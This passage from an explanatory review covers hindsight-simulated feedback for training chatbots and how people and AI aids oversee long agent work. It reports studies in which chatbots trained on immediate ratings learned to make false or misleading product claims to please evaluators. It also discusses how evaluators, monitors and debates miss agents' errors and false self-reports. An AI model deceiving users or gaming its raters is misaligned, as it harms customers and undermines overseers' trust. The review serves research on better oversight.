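The lie therefore scores higher than the honest answer under immediate ratings but lower under hindsight ratings. This can hold even if the simulation is inexact. If the world model wrongly put the probability at 30%, the lie would score −0.4, still below the honest answer. At 70%, the lie would score 0.4 and beat the honest answer, but the chatbot couldn't cause this error by being more persuasive. Random errors should also largely cancel out over thousands of conversations, whereas a convincing lie can raise immediate ratings every time.

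Liang and colleagues also calculated the largest error that stopping the simulation early can cause. When it covers N steps, a comparison between two versions of the AI can be off by at most γᴺ⁺¹ ÷ (1 − γ) times the range of the reward for one step, where γ is the weight given to each step's reward relative to the previous step's. With 50 steps, this limit is about 0.05 times that range if γ is 0.9, but about 60 times if γ is 0.99. The simulation may therefore have to run much longer when late effects count almost as much as early ones. The limit assumes that the outcomes shown are correct, so it doesn't account for errors in the simulation itself.

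### The experiments with simulated customers

Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation, the customer had one firm requirement and chose between three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbots were two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as the customer, the evaluator and the world model. For each setting, it compared 11,000 pairs of conversations and picked the one with better service in each pair. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 of these pairs for training and the other 1,000 for validation.

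They measured success by the customer's *true utility*. This was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that didn't meet the requirement. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. If the customer required 8K resolution and the two televisions that had it cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scored 1 and buying the other scored 0.77.

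The table shows results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping setting, with satisfaction also on a scale from −1 to 1. In PPO training, the model keeps producing new answers and a reward model scores them. DPO trains the model directly on a fixed set of comparisons.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
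| DPO, hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable and would have been better off buying nothing. In one conversation, the chatbot said that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. The version trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

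The harm was significantly greater with PPO than with DPO. A likely reason is that PPO has the model keep trying new answers, which gives it more chances to find ones that please the evaluator without helping the customer. In the restaurant and course settings, immediate ratings again raised satisfaction and lowered utility, while hindsight raised utility.

A utility of 0.18 is still far below 1. Even perfect advice would have averaged less than 1 because some customers had no suitable option, but part of the gap comes from a weakness in the method. In most of the experiments, evaluators saw only *partial hindsight*, which leaves out the options the customer turned down. Liang and colleagues report one failure in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight named only a $950 model, although it had information about a suitable one for $770.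 A customer who bought the $950 model would find that the racks were adjustable and have no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues also tested *oracle hindsight*, in which the evaluator gets all the information, but few real evaluators will ever have that.

The effects went beyond shopping, although both kinds of training used only shopping conversations. On TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on questions about hallucination was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

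*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, examined what the models had learned from immediate ratings. The researchers controlled what information the chatbot had about the feature the customer wanted. When the chatbot had information that the product lacked the feature, the share of answers claiming the product had it rose from 11.8% before training to 67.9% afterwards. When the chatbot had no information about the feature, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The models' internal probabilities suggested that they had stopped reporting the facts rather than become worse at tracking them.

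True but misleading statements also did more damage to customers' decisions after this training, with the estimated loss in utility rising from 0.49 to 0.89. Showing evaluators what happened to the customer might help them catch such statements, which checking facts alone would miss, but the follow-up did not test hindsight as a remedy.

### The study with human participants

In a separate study, Liang and colleagues had 200 people each shop for one product, using a chatbot trained either on immediate ratings or with hindsight. People chose questions from a menu, read answers the chatbot had generated earlier, decided whether to buy, and immediately rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

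| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the best evidence that immediate ratings from people are a problem, as well as those from simulated evaluators. The participants rated the two chatbots almost equally, although one gave much worse advice. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, people's first ratings did not correlate significantly with how well they ended up doing.

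The study is less informative about simulated outcomes because participants learned whether the product really met their requirement, so nobody had to rate advice after seeing a simulation that might be wrong. The study also didn't use their ratings to train anything. It covered only ten shopping scenarios, and participants had no money at stake in the purchase.

Human evaluators might have trained the chatbots differently if they disagreed with the AI evaluator. To check how closely they agree, Liang and colleagues had 30 people compare the two stores in each of ten training scenarios. The majority agreed with the AI every time. That is encouraging, but ten matches out of ten would not be surprising even if the true rate of agreement were 75%, and a majority vote hides disagreement between individuals.

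*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on real hindsight. For two weeks, eight people used a browser extension that asked them to rate their chatbot conversations, then asked again when a related email suggested that they might have acted on the advice. In 71 conversations rated twice, on average 44 hours apart, trust fell 32 times and rose eight times (p = 0.045). One participant, relying on a chatbot, had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the employer had repealed it.

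This fits the idea that immediate ratings are too favourable, but the change was statistically significant for only one of the five qualities, trust, and only barely. Being asked repeatedly may also have made people more critical, as one participant suggested.

### What a wrong simulator does

The television example allowed for random errors. Liang and colleagues tested a less accurate simulator, the chatbot's own small model. With PPO, true utility was 0.12 with this simulator, compared with 0.18 with the larger model, and much better than the −0.71 with immediate ratings.

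They did not test a simulator with a consistent bias, which is a greater danger. Suppose a world model never predicts that cheap televisions break after two years. Keeping the conversation out of its prompt removes the chatbot's reward for manipulating the forecast, but the same error still occurs in every simulation. Training will then favour advice to buy televisions that break, even if every statement the chatbot makes is true.

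Using one model for several roles may make such errors harder to notice. In these experiments, the same model simulated the outcome and rated the service, so it could have had the same blind spot in both roles. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), an overview of the field, points out that bias or overconfidence in an AI rater can distort what a model learns.

Research on simulated users suggests that consistent bias is common, at least when AI models imitate people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 AI models played customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative, which made the service agent look more successful than it was with people. They also rated the service more favourably than people did. GPT-5.1's overall scores were too high by 18% of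 the rating scale. Outside the GPT series, more capable models were not reliably more realistic. This casts doubt on Liang and colleagues' expectation that their method will improve as AI models become more capable, at least where the outcome depends on how people react.

Subtracting a fixed amount from such ratings would not solve the problem. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. The agents' success rates also varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user.

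In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how a poor simulator affects training. They trained one assistant in conversations with an AI model told to act like a user, and another with a model fitted to real users' messages. In a study with 283 people, the first assistant won only 51% of comparisons with the untrained version, although its scores with its simulated user had improved. The second won 58%. In a separate automated test, a larger simulator improved training only if it had been fitted to human data.

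These simulators produced the next message in a conversation, and training with a poor simulator did not improve the assistant but did not make it worse either. Inaccurate simulated consequences could do more harm because they determine which advice counts as good. Real outcomes would provide a check on the simulations. *Future-as-Label* (2026) argues for training on real outcomes because they add new evidence, while an AI judge only reassesses the information it already has.

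### From buying a television to hours of agent work

In the shopping experiments, a customer made one decision, and its success depended mainly on one fact that was already settled. An AI agent that spends a day changing a company's software takes many linked steps, and the effects may appear months later. If a simulator predicted each step correctly 99% of the time and any mistake made the later predictions wrong, it would get all 100 steps of a task right only 37% of the time. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a world model may not be enough for long, multi-stage processes.

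*CollabLLM* (2025), a related method, estimates the long-term value of a reply by having a simulated user continue the conversation. In a study with 201 people, training with this method raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4%. But the method also simulates only a short future, which ends with the conversation, so it wouldn't reveal that the finished document later caused a problem.

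It is also harder to keep the simulation independent of an agent's work. The world model can ignore what a chatbot says about a television because the claims don't change its resolution, but it can't predict a program's effects without the code the agent wrote. An organisation could withhold the agent's comments and its summary of the work, but training might still favour programs that the world model wrongly predicts will be harmless.

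Evaluators can't tell which steps were good from the outcome alone, even when it is accurate. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, studied this with AI judges and recorded runs of simulated household tasks, such as heating a mug and putting it on a table. The judges saw the whole run and scored each action. When asked whether the task would succeed, one judge gave an average score of 0.63 to actions that completed part of the task and 0.58 to actions that changed nothing. When asked whether the action had helped, it gave averages of 0.66 and 0.30.

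The wording also affected training. A small model trained only on whether each run succeeded completed 72.8% of test tasks. Adding the judge's scores for whether each action had helped raised this to 82.9%, while adding its predictions of success lowered it to 69.3%. If this applies to people, evaluators who see a simulated outcome should rate the separate steps as well as the whole. An overall rating alone would give good and bad steps equal credit, much as people seemed to do in the grid game that Nguyen and colleagues studied.

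The judge completed only 42.9% of the tasks when it had to choose the actions itself. That is promising for evaluators who couldn't do an agent's work themselves, because recognising a useful step afterwards may be easier than choosing it beforehand. However, these judges were AI models that saw what had actually happened. A person given a simulated future would have less reliable information and might have far more to read.

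A single simulated future can also mislead an evaluator by chance. A sensible change to a program might cause a failure in one simulated future out of 20. An evaluator who sees only that future may reject good work, and an evaluator who sees a lucky one may approve something reckless. Showing several simulated futures would give a fairer picture but take the evaluator longer.

### Relieving evaluators of forecasting without teaching them

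Hindsight simulation improves ratings because evaluators no longer have to forecast consequences themselves. Like a decision aid that forecasts the shop's stock, it doesn't teach people how to forecast.

The shopping experiments provide no evidence that evaluators learned anything. The evaluator whose ratings trained the chatbots was an AI model that stayed the same. Each human participant shopped only once, and nobody tested whether people became better at spotting a false claim in a later conversation. This may not matter for training a chatbot, since the aim is to improve the chatbot and the simulation can be run for every rating.

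It matters more for someone who approves agents' work in a company because, as with other decision aids, a person has to notice when the simulator is wrong and handle the cases it doesn't cover. An evaluator who has only rated finished predictions has had little practice at either.

Evaluators might get some of that practice if, like ShadowBox trainees, they wrote down their expectations and reasons before seeing the simulated outcome. To find out whether they had learned anything, researchers would have to test them without the simulator on new cases whose real outcomes are known. Testing them on simulated outcomes would not be enough, because evaluators who had only learned to predict a biased simulator would also do well.

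## Causal models and AI assistance for judging long agent work

An evaluator without a trustworthy simulation has to judge an agent's work from the finished product and the record of how the agent made it. Suppose an AI agent rewrites the shop's ordering software overnight. Early on, it assumes every supplier delivers in four weeks, so it sets the target for stock plus goods on order at 145 units for every product. The test data covers only four-week suppliers, and all the tests pass. In the morning, the evaluator gets a working program, a tidy summary and a record of several hundred steps.

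One supplier actually takes eight weeks, and its product needs a target of 205. When the new program takes over, the shop has 100 units of that product in stock and 105 on order, 60 more than the program's target. With sales of 15 a week, the program orders nothing for four weeks. The shelf looks normal through week 8 because earlier orders keep arriving. Then the stock falls, reaching 40 in week 12, and stays there. By then, the single assumption that caused the drop is in a three-month-old record.

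Agents can now do work long enough that such assumptions become hard to find. The testing organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. On its page about the measure, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities models need for AI research were also getting harder to measure. When a task is as long as a model's time horizon, half of the attempts fail, so someone has to tell which ones succeeded. METR can do this because its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, but the shop has no such criteria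 for what its stock will be in three months.

The records are also hard to read. *Atlas* (2026) describes 28 runs by a research agent, which lasted 84 minutes on average. Each run produced about 170 documents and other items, and left 22 options that the agent had put off. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) covers 96 much shorter runs by web-browsing agents. These runs averaged 12 steps, only three of which were needed to check the answer, and the researchers took about 20 hours to find those steps.

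Few people read that closely at work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight of agents mostly as spot checks and rules of thumb. In a survey of 116 developers in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 25% said they read every line of AI-written code thoroughly before running it. All but one had accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug.

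A quick look at the result can't replace this reading, because finished work tends to look complete whatever the user asked for. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), an AI judge saw full records of agents' work but not the users' instructions. It classified 98.9% of the runs as successful, both when they matched their paired instructions and when the researchers had swapped in different ones.

### Reverted code changes as a late outcome

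Software companies have one record of late outcomes, because developers sometimes undo, or *revert*, a change that caused trouble. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its output with AI. They analysed 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026.

The number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. But reverts did not rise as a share of all pull requests, which He et al. take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

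The revert rate isn't evidence that the missing reviews were unnecessary. A revert happens only after someone has noticed a fault, traced it to a particular change and decided to undo that change instead of repairing it. The shop would probably correct its ordering program with a new change, so the original error would never be counted. Growth also lowers the rate, because it divides reverts of older work by a much larger number of new pull requests. He et al. warn that reverts are a short-term measure that misses maintainability problems and many defects.

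The measure also counts pull requests that revert earlier changes, not the pull requests that were reverted. This is enough to track a company's overall quality, but to help evaluators, the company would have to link each revert to the original change and record what the evaluator could have seen at the time.

### What a causal model would tell an evaluator

A causal model of agent work would state which early choices affect which later results, after what delay, and what someone can check in the meantime. For the shop's new software, part of it might look like this:

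| Choice by the agent | Later result | Delay | What to check now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes that every supplier delivers in four weeks | Too little stock from slower suppliers | 9 to 12 weeks | The actual delivery times, and whether any supplier's orders drop to zero |
| Leaves returned goods out of the sales figures | Orders are too large and stock builds up | 4 weeks or more | One week of the program's figures against the shop's accounts |
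| Writes no test for late deliveries | A later change breaks this part unnoticed | Until someone makes such a change | Whether any test fails when this part of the code is switched off |

The last column is the most useful. The fault with the slow supplier doesn't affect the shelf until week 9, but the program stops ordering from that supplier in week 1. An evaluator who knows how delivery times affect orders can find the fault eight weeks earlier, from a number that would mean little without that knowledge.

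A company could build a causal model by working backwards from past failures. In *CUADebug* (2026), trained researchers first confirmed what had gone wrong at the end of an agent's run, then traced the record back to the earliest step that caused it and wrote down what the agent should have done there. The model should include the kinds of steps that repeatedly cause failures.

This method relies on people's judgment about causes. *AgenTracer* (2025) tests causes more directly by correcting steps in failed runs to find the error that decided the outcome, and by adding faults to successful runs to see whether they then fail. The shop could do the same by rerunning the agent's work with the correct delivery times. But this test needs results that arrive soon, and the shop would have to simulate 12 weeks of orders to see any difference on the shelf.

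The case for giving evaluators a causal model is inferred from studies of other groups. Task information helped students predict baseball results more accurately. Among people running simulated companies and countries, causal diagrams improved explanations more reliably than results. Since people in simulators seldom opened optional help and often needed to know only a few key relationships, a short list of checks for the choices that most often cause trouble seems better than a complete causal model of the software.

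### Turning old results into task information

Records of past work could show which checks matter most. In one invented example, a company has accepted 200 code changes written by agents and followed each for the same number of weeks.

| | Accepted | Later reverted | Share reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes without tests | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Changes with tests | 160 | 8 | 5% |
| All changes | 200 | 20 | 10% |

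With outcome feedback, a rater would hear, weeks after approving a change, that developers had reverted it. This would happen for one approved change in ten, and the rater would have to remember whether that change had tests. Task information states the pattern directly: "Developers later reverted 30% of accepted changes without tests and 5% of those with tests." In the lens model, missing tests are a cue whose correlation with reversal is 0.33.

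Rejecting every change without tests, 30% of which were reversed, would have prevented 12 reversals but lost 28 changes that lasted. Eight changes with tests would still have failed. This policy would be worthwhile only if a reversal does more than 2.3 times as much harm as losing a good change (28 ÷ 12). Usually it would be better to ask the agent for tests or to read changes without tests more closely.

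The company should also tell raters how certain the figures are. With only 40 changes without tests, the true rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%, compared with 3% to 10% for changes with tests. The ranges don't overlap, so the difference is probably real, but a ranking of ten cues based on samples this small would be mostly noise.

Equal follow-up matters because reversals take time. If the company had accepted half of the changes with tests just last week, developers would have had almost no chance to revert them, and the 5% figure would be far too low. When delays are long, the figures have to exclude the most recent work, so they always describe somewhat older agents than the ones raters are judging.

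A reliable cue may not cause the outcome it predicts. Perhaps vague instructions lead agents both to skip tests and to write faulty code. Adding tests would then help less than the table suggests. The company could find out by requiring tests for a random sample of changes and comparing how often developers revert those changes and the rest.

The difference matters once raters use the figures to train agents. If raters reward the presence of tests, training favours adding them, including tests that pass whatever the code does. A larger share of changes with tests would then be reversed, and the cue would lose its value. A rater who knows that tests help because they fail when the code is wrong can break the code on purpose and see whether a test fails.

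### Rejected work leaves no outcome

All of these figures describe accepted changes. A change that a rater rejects never goes into use, so nobody finds out whether it would have failed.

Continuing the invented example, suppose agents had submitted 140 changes without tests. Raters accepted the 40 that looked safest and rejected the rest. If the company had used the 100 rejected changes too, developers would have reverted 72 of them. The true revert rate for changes without tests would be 84 out of 140, or 60%, twice the 30% in the records. New raters who relied on the recorded rate might accept changes that their more careful predecessors would have rejected.

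In an extreme case, raters might accept a change without tests only when everything else about it is excellent. Those changes may then survive as often as accepted changes that have tests. The company might conclude from its records that tests don't matter and stop asking for them. The records of the well-run shop were misleading in the same way.

Raters' own experience is selective in the same way. A rater who wrongly trusts changes without tests will eventually see some of them fail, but one who wrongly distrusts an unusual style of code will reject it every time and never learn that it works. So raters can become steadily more cautious for no good reason, and years of practice won't correct it. *AgentHorizon* points out that rejecting successful runs also makes agents look less capable than they are and, if developers use the ratings for training, removes useful examples from the training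 data.

The share of pull requests that developers don't merge gives some idea of how much work leaves no outcome. At the company that He and colleagues studied, this share rose from 9% to 15%. Reviewers won't have rejected all of these pull requests, since authors also abandon their own changes. But an unmerged change can't later be reverted, so reverts can't show whether reviewers were right to keep it out.

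One remedy is to try a random sample of the rejected work and record the outcomes. If the company tried 25 of the 100 rejected changes and 18 failed, each sampled change would represent four rejected ones. The estimated failure rate for all changes without tests would be (12 + 4 × 18) ÷ 140, which gives the correct 60%. A real sample would be less exact, but it wouldn't be biased towards changes that raters liked.

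Some changes might delete customers' data, so the company would often have to run the sample on a copy of its systems instead of putting it into real use. This would reveal crashes but could miss faults that depend on real customers or months of use. If running a copy is too expensive, the company can at least tell raters how many similar changes it rejected, so they know the figures exclude those changes.

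### Help with reading an agent's record

AI can also help an evaluator directly, for example by summarising the record. Researchers have tested this with people judging agents' work, but mostly on tasks that took the agent minutes and had a known answer.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, began by watching 12 employees of a large technology company use an agent that browses the web. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed, but none of those three got to the right answer.

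In a second study, 12 people judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order, a text with citations explained the answer and linked to screenshots, and a list gave the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

| Summary | Correct verdicts when the agent was wrong | Correct verdicts when the agent was right | Average time |
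|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with its own three questions, so easier questions could explain some of the difference. No group worked without a summary. The researchers wrote the summaries by hand, so AI-written summaries might work less well. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. This may be why the flowchart did badly, since a sensible sequence of steps can still contain a wrong price.

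A list of assumptions would complement a causal model. The evaluator of the shop's software would have seen "all suppliers deliver in four weeks" in the list without searching the record, and would have seen from the causal model why it mattered. But someone has to notice an assumption to list it. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether AI monitors can find important choices that an agent didn't report to the user, such as assumptions it made when instructions were incomplete. It doesn't test the people who would use the monitors.

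A list can also include an agent's false claims. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues deliberately marked a requirement as met whenever the agent had recorded meeting it, even if it hadn't, because a summary written from the record would contain the same mistake.

In the third study, another version of the list helped 12 people find errors faster (0.65 standard deviations), but accuracy barely changed (0.18 standard deviations). When people missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85 standard deviations). An organisation that measured only speed and confidence would judge the new interface a clear success.

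Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different kind of help. An AI picked out the web pages that an agent's answer depended on, reopened them with the same searches and filters, and highlighted the relevant parts. Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half with this help and half with only the agent's answer, links and step-by-step record. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

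| | Without the evidence pages | With the evidence pages |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct, all tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Final answer correct when the agent was wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Final answer correct when the agent was right | 89.3% | 96.4% |
| Average time for a correct answer | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |

The evidence pages clearly saved time, but the difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. When the agent was wrong, people with the pages still gave a wrong answer in nine of 28 cases, compared with 11 of 28 without them. People also switched between working with and without the pages from one task to the next, so anything the pages taught them about checking could have helped them on the tasks without pages.

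In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about what an agent had done. They got 93% right with a new interface and 80% with a standard one (p = 0.031). This shows that an interface can make a record easier to understand. But the questions were about things like the agent's activities and output, and someone can know all of that without seeing that the agent relied on a false assumption.

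People were much better at confirming correct work than at catching errors in both studies that separate the two. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) also found that people generally judged AI-written plans and drafts less accurately when the researchers had planted errors in them. Overall accuracy can hide this weakness, because if an agent is right 90% of the time, an evaluator who approves everything will be 90% accurate while catching no errors.

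### Help with finding the faulty step

An evaluator may want to know which step caused a failure, both to correct the agent and to improve the causal model. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 computer science graduate students looked for this step in long records. They had practised on 100 runs, and an AI gave them factual summaries of what happened without suggesting where the error was.

When two students examined the same run, they chose the same step 40% of the time. Half of the pairs were within five steps of each other, and 38% were more than 20 steps apart. Trained people with AI help therefore often disagree about the cause of a failure. Nobody did the task without summaries, so the figures don't show how much the summaries helped. An evaluator approving new work has a harder job than the students, who already knew that every run had failed.

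People disagree less, but still considerably, when they only have to say whether a step contains an error. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three trained students inspected each step of 50 failed runs. Their agreement was 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A causal model based on one person's reading of each failure would therefore contain many doubtful links.

AI can search for the faulty step, but it has trouble finding early errors. *TrajAudit* (2026) describes an automated system that found 54% to 57% of errors in the middle of a run, depending on the AI model it used, but only 19% to 26% of those in the first fifth. An error in the middle often shows up as a change from correct to incorrect work, but after an early planning mistake, everything that follows is consistent with the mistake. The agent that rewrote the shop's software made its wrong assumption near the beginning, so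 such a search would probably have missed it. An evaluator with a causal model could instead start by checking the assumptions that have caused trouble before.

An AI's guess about the faulty step may also influence the person who checks it. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of 1,794 runs with more than 63,000 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, then two people reviewed each complete run and made the final decision. This is a sensible way to handle so many records, but reviewers who see a plausible draft first may not search as hard for other explanations.

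*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) summarises earlier experiments with decision aids, in which people were less likely to over-rely on AI if they had to work on a problem before seeing its answer, although this took more effort. People also relied on AI more when checking it took more effort, as it does with long records. Evaluators could therefore mark the steps they suspect before opening the AI's suggestions. The evidence comes from other tasks, so how well this would work with agent records is a guess.

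### Critiques and debates

An AI can argue about an agent's work instead of summarising it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research from 2022 and 2024 in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The AI critics sometimes reported problems that didn't exist, so an evaluator has to check the critique as well as the work.

This extra checking takes time even when it turns out to be unnecessary. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial with engineers at Meta. Reviewers who saw AI-written fixes based on their comments took longer, even if they neither accepted nor rejected the fixes, because they felt responsible for checking them. The slowdown disappeared when the company hid the fixes behind a click. The paper reports review time but not accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the longer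 reviews were better.

In a *debate*, two AIs defend opposite answers and a person decides between them. Each AI is meant to expose the other's mistakes, which the person might not find alone. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debating scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate with three short turns on each side, and chose again. About half of them began with a false general belief about the topic.

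| What people got | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One AI adviser arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, with several people's votes combined | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| A debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |

The improvements from the debate and from combined votes were both statistically significant (p = 0.028 for each). People could also question a single adviser, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, but on average this did not make them more accurate. An evaluator who asks an agent to explain its own work is in a similar position, because the agent presents only one side.

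People who had read a debate still got more than four questions in ten wrong, while guessing would get five in ten wrong. In each of those cases, a false argument persuaded the person or no one refuted it convincingly. That error rate is high for someone approving important work, even if debate is better than relying on a single adviser.

Replacing the human judge with an AI doesn't reliably solve this. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79% with debate, though the drop was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068).

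Debates about agent work would also be harder to settle than those in Carro and colleagues' experiment, where the researchers knew which statement was true. If two AIs argue about whether a program will cause trouble in three months, both may be sincere and wrong. A causal model could make such a debate more useful by turning it into questions someone can answer today, such as whether any supplier takes longer than four weeks.

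*Confirmation bias* (2025) concludes from two studies that it remains difficult to help people judge an AI that is usually right. In one, GPT-4 guided people's research into its own answers.

The question on a related point comes closest to testing learning in these experiments. Before the debate, people judged one statement about a topic such as supersonic aircraft. Afterwards they judged a different statement that the debate hadn't covered. Carro and colleagues describe the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% as a benefit that carried over, but it was far from statistically significant (p = 1.0). The second question also came straight after the debate and concerned the same topic. A better test would have evaluators judge new agent work without help some weeks later. The studies of summaries, evidence pages and fault-finding measured people while they had help, so the best clues to what evaluators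 would retain still come from students who lost access to chatbots and doctors who lost access to detection software.
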